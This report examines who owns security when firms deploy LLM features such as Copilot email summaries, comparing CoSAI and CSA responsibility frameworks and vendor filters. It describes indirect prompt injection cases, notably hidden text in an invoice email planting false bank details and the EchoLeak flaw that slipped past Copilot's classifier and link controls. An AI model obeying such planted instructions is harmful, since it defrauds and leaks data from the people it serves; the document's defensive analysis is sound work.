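# Who owns AI security when an organisation deploys LLM features

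## What needs an owner when a company turns on an LLM feature?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write by predicting one small piece of text (a token) after another. An LLM feature is a function in ordinary software that uses one of these models, such as a button that summarises a long email thread or a search box that answers questions in full sentences. The model provider trains and supplies the model. The application vendor, sometimes the same company, builds the model into a product and sells it. The deploying organisation turns the feature on for its staff or customers.

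An LLM feature raises security concerns because the model reads text written by outsiders, and staff then act on its output. At a hypothetical firm with 2,000 staff, an email assistant bought from a large vendor produces 40,000 summaries a day, or twenty per employee. Nobody at the firm trained a model or wrote any of the assistant's code.

### One email, from click to log entry

Suppose an employee in the firm's accounts department opens a long thread with a supplier and presses the summary button. The steps below follow the documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in Outlook, Word and its other office programs. Other products differ in the details.

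Employees choose whether to click a button, but the vendor and the firm, and sometimes mostly the vendor, determine whether they have one. When Microsoft gave a wider group of Outlook users a Summarize button between August and October 2025, it turned the button on by default for those eligible, so a company could get the feature without anyone there deciding to adopt it.

Next, the software fetches emails, files or web pages and gives them to the model along with the user's request. This material is called retrieved context. Microsoft calls this step grounding, and in Copilot it can draw on the user's emails, chats and documents. The vendor's code picks what to fetch, but only from what the employee already has permission to open, and the firm sets those permissions. If the firm has left a payroll folder open to all staff, the software can fetch payroll data for any of them. Some of the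 text, such as the supplier's emails, comes from outside the firm.

The vendor's software combines standing instructions, the employee's request and the retrieved context into one prompt and sends it to the model. Microsoft uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic and matches them to particular features. The model provider controls the model's training, and the vendor chooses the model and writes the instructions, so the firm controls very little at this step.

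Microsoft filters both prompts and responses with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. A flag from a classifier can stop a response from reaching the user. Microsoft also runs security, compliance and privacy checks on what the model returns. It operates all of these controls but lets administrators adjust some settings.

The summary appears at the top of the thread, and Microsoft may add numbered citations that open the email behind a point. The employee then decides whether to pay the supplier's invoice based on the summary or read the emails first.

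The last item is an entry in the audit log, which records who or what accessed which data and when. Microsoft's list of fields includes the user, the time, the files and emails that Copilot accessed, the name of the model, and a flag for any file in which the software detected an attack on the model. The message fields contain identification numbers rather than text, but Microsoft lets administrators view the text of prompts and responses in a separate tool. The vendor designs the record, while the firm decides whether auditing is on, who may see the results, and whether anyone reviews them.

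### How this differs from older software

Firms have bought software from vendors for decades and have mostly worked out who fixes what. LLM features disrupt those arrangements, mainly because the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only process.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older one. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database in a form that it can never treat as a command. He points out that LLMs have no equivalent, because the vendor's instructions and the supplier's email reach the model in one prompt, and the model predicts the next token from all of it.

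Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. It is indirect when the text is in content that someone asked the model to process. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview. In David C's view, the attack may never have a complete cure, so whoever owns the risk has to accept that some of it will remain whatever products and filters are in place.

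Vendors label text that comes from outside sources, and the labels help somewhat. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside several models to see why the labels don't help more. They found that the models represented text that sounded like a user's request as a user's request, even when its label marked it as content from elsewhere. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security non-profit OWASP, still called prompt injection unsolved in June 2026. Real products have had this weakness too. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data.

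However, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that injection attacks were succeeding less often over time. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret file. None of the more than 6,000 emails succeeded.

That is a good result, but it does not rule out successful attacks on a firm that produces 40,000 summaries a day. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no successes in 6,000 tries is still compatible with a true success rate of about one in 2,000. If one in a thousand of the firm's summaries drew on a hostile email, it would face 40 attempts a day, and at that success rate, as a rough estimate, one would succeed every fifty days. Irarrázaval's assistant had also inferred early on that it was probably in a security exercise,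 which may have made it harder to trick than usual. Only leaked secrets counted as failures in the test, so a summary that passed on a false bank detail would not have been recorded as one.

The output also varies. Most LLMs pick each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) explains that even at a temperature of zero, the same input can give different results because of how the hardware schedules its work. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5 could not change the setting at all. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation in two small and now dated models. With identical prompts at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%.

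Much of this is harmless rewording. When researchers ran GPT-5 three times on the same set of tasks, its success rate was close to 96% each time. But if the accounts employee paid the wrong bank account in March, running the same thread through the assistant in April may not reproduce the summary they relied on. The vendor may also have changed the model or its instructions in between. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for LLM applications, points out that the system an inspector examines may differ from the one people are using a week later. The firm therefore learns less from testing the feature once before buying it than it would from testing a payroll program the same way.

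The person reading a summary doesn't see all the text the model was given. Some of it may come from files the employee never opened. An email can also contain hidden text that the software can still read. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an invoice email that used such text to have the summariser add a false change of payment details. Summaries can also be wrong without an attacker, and Microsoft warns that Copilot may include information that none of its sources contain. Planted and spontaneous errors look the same to the employee because both appear in fluent prose.

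### The three jobs

Out of all this come three pieces of work that somebody has to do for as long as the feature is on.

Someone needs to own the job of checking that content is safe for the model to process. Unsafe content includes hostile text from outside the firm and confidential text from inside that the firm would rather keep out of summaries. If nobody owns this check, the firm assumes that the vendor's filter handles it, while the vendor assumes that the firm has tidied its permissions and marked its confidential files. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but together they let an unsafe email reach the model.

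Logging and reviewing suspicious outputs also needs an owner. Reading all 40,000 daily summaries at a minute each would take 83 people a full eight-hour day, so someone has to decide what counts as suspicious and who reviews it. The flag in the audit log is only a start. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from the success of the attack, and a detector trained to spot the instruction may not show whether the model followed it. A person has to compare the flagged email with the summary. If that is nobody's job, the entries go unread, and the firm learns of the false bank detail when the real supplier asks to be paid.

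The remaining job is deciding when staff may rely on a summary and when they must read the original. Microsoft tells users to check the source materials and verify what Copilot gives them, but an employee who reads the thread behind every one of twenty summaries saves hardly any time. Without a rule, 2,000 employees will each decide for themselves which summaries to check, and someone handling payments may well be less careful than someone reading a newsletter.

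The gaps get worse once something has gone wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group whose contributors include Cisco, Meta and Anthropic, describes a familiar sequence in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. CoSAI is promoting its own remedy and doesn't count how often this happens. Still, Chaturvedi and colleagues reach a similar view from the research literature, writing that deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor and a traceable record of how the system produced a given output.

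### Accountable and responsible

The person responsible for a task carries it out, while the person accountable for it answers for the result, even when someone else does the work. At the example firm, an analyst may be responsible for reading the flagged log entries, while the manager is accountable and must explain to the board why nobody read them. Accountability also differs from transparency and legal liability, though Chaturvedi and colleagues think people confuse them too often. A firm can publish its logs or pay compensation without anyone having to explain the decision that caused the trouble.

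A RACI chart is a table that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted beforehand and informed for each task. Several parties may be responsible for a task, but only one should be accountable. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) makes having exactly one accountable party per activity its governing principle. A first attempt for the example firm might look like this.

| Job | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
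|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that content is safe to process | Vendor runs the filter; firm's IT staff set permissions and options | One named manager at the firm | Firm's security staff | Staff who use the summaries |
| Log and review suspicious outputs | Vendor's software writes the log; firm's security staff read it | One named manager at the firm | Vendor's support team | Departments whose mail the problem touched |
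| Decide when staff must read the original | Department heads write the rule; staff follow it | One named manager at the firm | Firm's security and legal staff | All staff with the feature |

The three managers can be different people, and which office each should sit in is a separate question. If the tasks are narrow enough, a manager at the firm can answer for content checks even though the firm did not build the filter and cannot see inside it, and even though CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for an application's safety systems. The vendor answers for whether its filter works as described, and the manager answers for the judgement that such a filter was good enough for the firm's mail. An entry such as "IT and the vendor, jointly" would not work, because after a bad payment each could sincerely say that the other was looking after it.

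## How is security work split between the model provider, the software vendor and the customer?

Most published answers extend a chart that cloud companies drew up to divide security work with their customers. That chart works well because each side can usually tell which machines and programs are its own. This is harder with an LLM feature where, for example, the customer's mailbox, the vendor's filter and the provider's model all handle the same email.

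### The cloud model

A shared responsibility model is a published division of security work between a supplier of computing power and the company that rents it. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon's cloud business responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that lets many customers use one physical machine. A customer who rents a virtual machine updates its operating system, configures its firewall and secures the programs that run on it.

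The customer's share of the security work depends on the type of service it buys. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), it rents bare computing power and does most of the security work. With platform as a service (PaaS), it builds an application on tools that the supplier runs. With software as a service (SaaS), it buys a finished application, such as the example firm's email assistant. The customer's share shrinks from IaaS to SaaS but doesn't disappear. For example, AWS runs the operating system and platform behind its storage service, but customers still have to classify their data and decide who can open it.

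AWS lists patching (fixing known flaws in software) as a shared control, meaning that AWS patches its infrastructure and the customer patches its own operating systems and applications. Because these are separate jobs, it is usually clear who should have patched a program that an attacker used to get in. Responsibility is harder to assign when AI versions of the shared responsibility model use "shared" for a single job that two companies do together.

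### The first AI versions

In *Generative AI*, Manral (2023) made an early attempt to divide this work for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Manral kept the three service types. Under IaaS, the customer trained and ran its own model and filtered its own prompts. Under PaaS, the supplier hosted the model and could provide some of the prompt controls. Under SaaS, the customer was responsible for application security and much of the prompt filtering, although Manral noted that it could see neither the model nor the grounding. The example firm would therefore have had to filter prompts it could not see, because the vendor's software assembles them. Later frameworks mostly moved prompt filtering to the supplier.

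Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer gathers material and builds the prompt, and the usage layer covers what people do with the result. Whoever performs a task generally secures it, although a supplier may leave some controls for the customer to configure.

When the accounts employee summarises a supplier's email thread, the click and the decision to pay belong to the usage layer, and the code that fetches the thread belongs to the application layer. Microsoft wants safety systems at both technical layers, the platform and the application. The platform's system filters harmful inputs and outputs, and the application's system inspects the content that goes into the prompt, including the supplier's email.

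For Copilot, the vendor does that work. In its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole application, including its safety systems. The customer manages access, classifies its data, trains its staff and sets policies. It must also make sure that people review outputs and use them appropriately. That is a large duty for a firm with 40,000 summaries a day, and Microsoft leaves the firm to work out how to do it. Microsoft's terms also forbid customers from intentionally circumventing Copilot's safety filters. Without Microsoft's agreement, this may limit how far the firm can test the filters it depends on.

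Microsoft recommends that organisations start with SaaS because it requires the least expertise. This is sensible advice for a firm with no machine learning staff, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in giving it because it sells Copilot. However, CoSAI lists limited visibility into the model and dependence on the supplier's safety systems among the risks of SaaS.

It is unclear whether AWS has published a shared responsibility model for AI. CoSAI wrote in May 2026 that AWS had not, but AWS's *New compliance guide available* refers to one by name. A firm buying AI services from AWS should ask for the document.

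Microsoft's version divides the work between Microsoft and the customer, and doesn't list the model providers OpenAI and Anthropic separately. This suits a customer who wants one company to call, but it is less suitable for a customer of a small vendor, which may rent its model from one company and its computing from another. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern IT, published an analogy with three parties. The model provider is a car manufacturer, the platform is a dealership or rental company, and the customer is the driver, who has to check the output and is responsible for any accident.

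The driving analogy fits an employee who pastes a summary into a contract without reading it. It fits prompt injection badly, because a stranger can influence the steering by sending an email with hidden text that the driver may never see. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related complaint that AI developers in general often leave security to end users who cannot fully assess the risks.

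### The Cloud Security Alliance's list of controls

CSA released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. It has 247 control objectives, up from 243, in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). CSA wrote separate guidance for model providers, application providers, cloud providers, customers, and "orchestrated service providers", which work in the layer between models and applications. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the accompanying assessment and audit materials are as important as the additional controls. These materials include a 320-question questionnaire that buyers can send to vendors instead of writing their own.

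The matrix is much clearer than the 2023 proposal about who filters inputs and outputs. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) makes providers responsible for screening inputs from every source for hostile patterns. Customers check that this screening is good enough and that the product fits safely into their own systems. The guidelines split output screening in the same way. Under this division, the example firm doesn't build a filter for its supplier's emails, but it has to find out what the vendor's filter does.

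CSA wants providers to use mechanisms, such as marker strings around the user's text, that let a model clearly distinguish instructions from data. No one can currently meet this control in full. David C and Ye and colleagues explain why such labels help only partly. The firm can confirm that the vendor uses markers and ask how often they failed in testing, but it should not record the problem as solved.

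CSA also tells customers to assign internal owners for vendor risk, regulatory compliance, and the fit between the AI system and the business. These are reasonable starting points, but the drafting is careless in places. CSA uses "SSRM" for both the shared security responsibility model and supply chain security risk management. Companies should fix this before copying the guidelines into their own policies.

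Separate audits can also leave a gap. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) directs a model provider's audits at areas such as training data, model design and validation, and each provider's independent assessment covers only the parts it is responsible for. The firm could therefore have a clean report on the model and another on the application without anyone having tested the assistant with the firm's permissions and mail. CSA asks customers to check providers' reports for gaps that matter to their own use, such as this one.

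### CoSAI's five layers and eight roles

CoSAI's governing board approved version 1.0 of its framework on 26 May 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance that focuses on who should be accountable for each part of an AI system rather than on which controls to install. Its central rule, which the example firm's RACI chart followed, is that every activity should have a single accountable party.

The framework has five layers. The business and usage layer covers the company's policies, regulatory duties and staff. The information layer covers data and who may use it, including data that employees paste into outside chatbots. The application layer is the assistant itself, the platform layer is the service that runs the model, and the last layer is the model provider. Requirements pass downwards, so if managers decide that payroll data must stay out of summaries, the people working on the lower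 layers must implement that decision.

CoSAI then describes eight kinds of actor, which it calls personas. One company can be several of them at once.

| Persona | Main security duties | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train and test the model; publish its known weaknesses | The company that supplies the model |
| AI platform provider | Secure the computing services; report incidents on them | The vendor or its cloud supplier |
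| AI model serving | Run the model safely; validate inputs and outputs | The vendor or whoever hosts the model |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Secure software that lets models plan and use tools | The vendor, if the assistant uses such software |
| Application developer | Build guardrails, input validation, output filters and access controls | The vendor |
| Data provider | Check the quality and origin of data; classify it | The firm, for its own files and mail |
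| AI system governance | Set acceptable levels of risk; plan for incidents | Managers at the firm |
| AI system users | Follow the rules; report anything odd | The accounts employee |

CoSAI's data provider role includes anyone who supplies "inference data", meaning data that a model uses while answering. Read literally, that includes an attacker who emails a fake invoice. Attackers won't check their data for quality, so somebody else has to take over the data provider's duties for text that comes from outside.

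### How duties move between SaaS, PaaS and IaaS

If the firm's IT staff built their own summariser on a cloud platform instead of buying one, the firm would become the application developer and have to supply the guardrails. A large company may well buy an email assistant and build a contract search tool, and it then needs a separate chart for each. The table below condenses CoSAI's division. CoSAI adds another category for platforms on which customers build agents, with scales for autonomy and human intervention.

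| Layer | SaaS | PaaS | IaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Customer sets policy and trains staff; supplier offers administrative controls | Customer handles governance, compliance and training | Customer |
| Information | Customer governs and classifies data; supplier filters content and encrypts data | Customer governs data and privacy; supplier encrypts data | Customer, with the supplier keeping its data isolated |
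| Application | Supplier designs and secures it; customer configures it | Customer designs and secures it; supplier offers tools | Customer |
| Platform | Supplier runs the model and guardrails | Supplier runs the computing and basic guardrails; customer chooses the model | Customer runs the model and guardrails; supplier provides computing and storage |
| Model | Supplier | Supplier provides models; customer evaluates them | Customer obtains the model and answers for its safe deployment |

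CoSAI divides the prompt more finely and assigns an accountable party to each part. It describes that party as responsible for the state of that input.

| Part of the prompt | SaaS | PaaS | IaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions | Application developer | Customer | Customer |
| Retrieved context | Application developer | Shared | Customer |
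| Agent's planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Application developer | Agentic provider | Customer |
| Model's built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

This is the framework's most useful table for an LLM feature because it tracks the text that the model reads. However, it plainly breaks CoSAI's own rule by marking retrieved context under PaaS as "Shared", with no indication of who is responsible for which part. If the firm built its contract search tool this way and a hostile document got into the results, the firm and its platform supplier would again be arguing over who was responsible.

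### A leaking chatbot and a false bank detail

CoSAI illustrates the framework with a chatbot that serves a company's customers. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database.

CoSAI assigns each failed protection to a different party. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for isolating customers from one another, which limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails, input validation and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having an incident plan.

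Four parties are accountable for one leak without breaking the rule, because each answers for a different control. Asking which controls failed is better than asking whose fault the leak was, because the company can then send each repair to that control's owner.

The model provider's work offers less protection than it appears to. If prompt injection has no complete cure, a provider can document the weakness and keep improving the model, yet still supply one that attackers can sometimes trick. The documentation then serves partly as a warning to software vendors and customers, who have to plan for the remaining attacks.

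It is also unclear from the case who runs the response. CoSAI expects the customer's governance staff to have plans and assign accountability. An appendix to its framework includes a sample prompt about the same leak, which users can give to an AI model along with the framework. In it, users ask the model who is responsible for detecting the attack, containing it, eradicating it and learning from it, but the framework contains no worked answer. A company should assign these responsibilities before an incident, and a person should check whatever the model suggests.

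Most of the protections in CoSAI's case would do nothing against the invoice email from the previous section, whose hidden text put a false bank detail into the summary. Isolating customers from one another doesn't help because the email is in the firm's own mailbox, and access controls don't help because the employee is allowed to open it. Data classification may also miss the email, since it need not contain anything confidential.

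The remaining defences are the model's resistance to attack, the vendor's guardrails, and whatever the firm tells employees to do before they pay. CoSAI makes the customer organisation responsible for usage policy. Its list of users' duties covers following policies, reporting anomalies and limiting the data they enter, but not comparing a summary with the original. Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces without an attacker, are outside CoSAI's scope. The accounts employee can't tell a planted account number from a hallucinated one, so the firm needs one rule that covers both.

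### Who owns a hostile email in a staff mailbox?

CoSAI's tables support two answers on who is responsible for an email that the assistant retrieves. The prompt table assigns retrieved context under SaaS to the application developer, which makes the email the vendor's responsibility. The table of layers, however, assigns data governance to the customer, and a staff mailbox is the customer's data.

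Neither the vendor nor the firm can take responsibility for the email at every stage. The vendor didn't choose the firm's suppliers and can't know whether one of them has really changed banks. The firm can't see how the vendor's software builds the prompt. CoSAI expects the firm to classify its data, but that classification mainly sorts data by sensitivity, and a hostile email may contain nothing sensitive.

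In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, security consultant Chuvala (2026) applies the framework to Anthropic's products and argues that the one-party rule holds if a company defines its activities narrowly enough. For example, keeping an application running and keeping its model available are separate activities that may belong to different suppliers.

The same method works fairly well for the email. The firm is responsible for which messages its mail system lets in and which mailboxes the assistant may read. Once the software fetches a message, the vendor is responsible for inspecting it, labelling it as outside text and acting on any warning. The model provider is responsible for how easily planted text can redirect the model. The firm is then responsible for accepting the remaining risk, which fits CoSAI's instruction that governance staff set acceptable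 levels of risk.

Responsibility for settings should also be split between the customer and the vendor. If a customer's administrator weakens a filter and an attack gets through, the customer is responsible for that choice, while the vendor remains responsible for how the filter performs at each setting.

The weakness of this method is that CoSAI mostly leaves the divisions to the companies involved. A vendor drafting the list will tend to define its own activities narrowly, so the firm should write its own version before it signs, using real examples such as the invoice email, and ask the vendor to object to anything it won't accept.

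Even when tasks are divided carefully, not every CoSAI entry fits Copilot. For content filtering and moderation, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the customer organisation responsible, with the application developer in a supporting role. But Microsoft runs Copilot's classifiers. Under this split, the example firm would have to carry out filtering it cannot operate, OpenAI or Anthropic would be accountable for the result, and Microsoft would only provide support. CoSAI's own SaaS table, by contrast, assigns content filtering to the supplier.

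CoSAI may have written the row for companies that build their own applications. Its separate table for the application layer supports this, since it makes the customer organisation responsible for carrying out application design and integration security, which a SaaS customer doesn't do. The row could instead concern hateful or abusive content, which model providers do a lot to prevent, but CoSAI puts that kind of content outside its scope. For a bought assistant, the firm should ignore the row and make the vendor accountable for how its filter performs.

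CoSAI is also inconsistent about user training. It makes the application developer responsible for carrying out the training and the customer organisation accountable for it, but its SaaS table lists training as the customer's work. The table's version is more practical, because a vendor can explain its product but can't teach the customer's accounts department the firm's payment rules.

CoSAI's evidence table, which sets out what documents should prove that each layer has an owner, has two accountable parties for three of the five layers:

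- For information, it lists the customer organisation and the model provider.
- For the application, it lists the application developer and the agentic provider.
- For the platform, it lists the platform provider and the model provider.

Chuvala's argument covers part of this, because a layer contains many activities and the rule applies to each one. For example, the customer could supply a privacy assessment while the model provider supplies a description of its training data. But the information row leaves out the application developer, whom CoSAI makes accountable for retrieved context under SaaS. The developer is therefore accountable for the fetched email but has no stated duty to produce evidence at the layer where CoSAI deals with data.

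The CoSAI framework also has smaller flaws. CoSAI describes eight personas but claims "5 personas" when comparing the framework with older ones. It assigns input validation to both the application developer and whoever serves the model. Checking twice could be sensible, but CoSAI doesn't say how the two checks differ. Its summary matrix marks the supplier's side "provider-managed" in all twenty cells, even where it also says that the customer has full accountability and the supplier offers no default controls.

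These are faults in a first version, and CoSAI expects to revise it. They matter now because CoSAI tells companies to put responsibility matrices into their vendor contracts. A firm that copied the published tables would write their contradictions into its contracts, and a vendor's lawyer would quickly find them after a bad payment. The one-party rule and the prompt table are worth adopting, but the firm should write the other rows itself.

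### Incidents, contracts and liability

The best argument for these frameworks is that they speed up the response to an incident. At the launch, CoSAI argued that the longer a company takes to work out who is responsible for a failure, the longer the failure takes to fix. Suppose the real supplier rings the example firm to ask for payment. Unless the chart has been completed, the analyst may spend the first day finding out who at the vendor must explain what the filter did with the email and who at the firm can suspend the assistant.

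A chart can also expose gaps before an incident. CoSAI recommends that companies take 30 days to list their AI systems, review their contracts and find unclear boundaries. Over the next 90 days, they should set up a governance committee, update the contracts and rehearse incidents with their vendors. CSA recommends a similar rehearsal, in which the customer pretends that a vendor has reported a security incident and tests how well its own staff respond. A rehearsal can show a firm that it doesn't know who would answer the vendor's call.

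CSA's list is the more practical of the two for contracts. CSA recommends that service agreements cover the division of security duties, logging and monitoring, service changes, incident communication and the right to audit. CoSAI adds a list of evidence to request, including model descriptions, attack test results and security test summaries. A firm with 2,000 staff may not be able to change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can ask for these documents and choose another product if the answers are poor.

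CoSAI promises faster vendor responses, simpler procurement and faster sales for vendors, but gives no measurements, so it is uncertain how much all this helps. The claims about incident response are plausible, since people can act sooner when they know a job is theirs. CoSAI's claim that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing" is less plausible, because companies can agree on who owns a filter and still disagree about whether it failed.

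Suppliers also did much of the writing for CoSAI. Contributors and reviewers included people from Cisco, Meta, Google, Amazon and Anthropic, and companies like these benefit when customers accept more of the work. However, CoSAI made model providers accountable for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection, a responsibility some of those companies may have preferred to leave out.

The clearest limit of CoSAI's framework, which CoSAI acknowledges, is that it "does not define consequences for accountability failures". It leaves enforcement, liability and repair to regulation, contracts and company policy. If a firm sends $50,000 to an attacker because its vendor's filter missed a hidden instruction, the framework's chart can show that the vendor must explain the failure and fix the filter. The law and the companies' contract determine whether the vendor owes the firm any of the money.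 CSA advises customers to negotiate financial remedies and indemnities, and the firm has to do this before it loses the money. Indemnities are promises to cover another party's losses.

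## Who should check that content is safe for the model to process?

The vendor should run the filters and repair them when they fail. The deploying organisation should decide which content can reach the model and how much data an attacker could access if a filter missed something. The main disagreement between vendors and security researchers is over whether every successful injection counts as a flaw that the vendor has to repair.

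### Five places to check an email

A hostile email passes five points where someone could stop it or limit the damage. The example firm runs none of these checks itself, but it can influence most of them.

| Point | What happens there | Who runs the check | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Software scans email before delivery | Supplier of the mail security product | Buy the protection, cover every mailbox, correct mistakes |
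| Retrieval | The assistant fetches emails and files | Vendor, within the firm's rules | Set permissions, labels and blocking rules |
| Model input | A classifier looks for planted instructions, and the software marks outside text | Vendor | Ask for test results and run its own tests |
| Model output | The vendor checks the answer before releasing it | Vendor | Adjust whatever settings the vendor offers |
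| Display | The product removes risky links and images and warns the user | Vendor | Teach staff what the warnings mean |

Microsoft announced the gateway check for Defender for Office 365, its mail security product, in July 2026 and planned a general release for early September. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, Defender treats an email containing a prompt injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it before any assistant can read it. The check is on by default, but only for customers who have Defender's Plan 2 or a more expensive licence that includes it. A firm on a cheaper licence has to pay more or rely on the later checks.

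A firm that has bought the protection can also have a gap if its licences don't cover shared mailboxes. Many accounts departments receive invoices at a shared address, and Copilot can read any shared mailbox that the employee using it has permission to open. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) therefore recommends a Plan 2 licence for every shared mailbox that receives outside email. Whoever buys the firm's licences is making a security decision, possibly without knowing it.

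At the retrieval stage, the firm has more control. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from using any email sent from outside the company. Microsoft has released the rule as a preview and plans a general release in late January 2027. The email stays in the inbox, but Copilot can't find or summarise it. The rule also applies to old messages, so staff may get a different answer to a question they asked the day before.

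For the accounts department, this rule would remove much of the reason for having the assistant, because the threads it summarises come from suppliers. An administrator can limit the rule to certain people, and Office 365 for IT Pros suggests executives, whom attackers may target. But limiting it to executives would leave out the accounts staff, who are probably the most likely to receive a false invoice. The rule also wouldn't catch an email from a colleague's hijacked account, which would count as internal.

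The vendor does nearly all the work of securing the model's input. Microsoft (2025) trains its classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new ones appear. Microsoft also developed Spotlighting, which marks outside text by putting random markers around it, inserting a special character between the words, or converting it into a code that the model can read. Standing instructions tell the model not to obey the marked text. The deploying firm can't retrain the classifier or rewrite those instructions.

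The vendor can still remove dangerous material after the model has answered. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and blocks images hosted on outside servers, because loading such an image can send company data to those servers. Google also asks users to confirm risky actions.

### What the filters do with a suspicious email

Google and Microsoft handle a detected injection differently. When an employee asks Google's Gemini to summarise several emails and one contains a malicious prompt, Google leaves that email out and shows the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons". If every email is suspicious, Gemini reports that it has blocked a security risk. According to Microsoft's Nakibly (2025), Copilot ignores the planted instructions once it has detected them.

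Google's approach is more cautious, but it does more harm when the filter is wrong. If the filter wrongly excluded one legitimate email in a thousand, and each summary covered a single email, the example firm's 40,000 daily summaries would leave out about 40 legitimate emails. Google asks users to report mistakes, but its notice, as worded, doesn't identify the missing email, and an employee in a hurry may not look for it.

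Outsiders can't easily tell how well either filter works. Gavish (2026), who works on Google's security team for generative AI, describes a sensible test in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a new defence. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no success rates, and Microsoft's notice about the Defender check gives no detection rate. Buyers can't use this evidence to compare the two products or work out how many hostile emails would get through.

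Microsoft designs Copilot on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed, and tries to stop those from doing harm. It separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Classifiers and Spotlighting are probabilistic, so Microsoft expects some injections to get past them. Permission limits are deterministic, because the assistant can't leak a file that it can't open.

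This design is good for preventing leaks but, like most of the protections in CoSAI's chatbot example, it does little about the false bank details in the invoice email.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented failure of these checks is EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let a single email leak company data. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. If an employee who had received the email later asked Copilot an ordinary question on a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions in it. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

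The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records a critical severity of 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier and then several later controls on links and images. The researchers found a way through the weaknesses in each control. Five checkpoints give less protection when one attacker can study them together.

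Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that customers had nothing to install. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service with no recorded exploitation. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

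Microsoft took about five months to repair the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss said part of the delay was due to how new the flaw was, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Even Microsoft, with its large security department, had not fully settled which of its teams should handle an injection.

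During those months, customers could not have repaired Copilot and had no public warning that it needed repair. Aim reasonably kept quiet until the fix was ready, because an early announcement would have helped attackers. Customers therefore can't rely on reacting to such a flaw when it is announced. Their data has to be protected beforehand, and the only protection they fully control is limiting what the assistant can reach. A firm that had closed its payroll folder to the accounts department in 2024 would have kept payroll out of any leak through an accounts employee's Copilot.

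EchoLeak is one of several such flaws in Copilot. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that could have let attackers steal data after one click. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered another leak, which the security company Varonis found and Microsoft again fixed on its servers.

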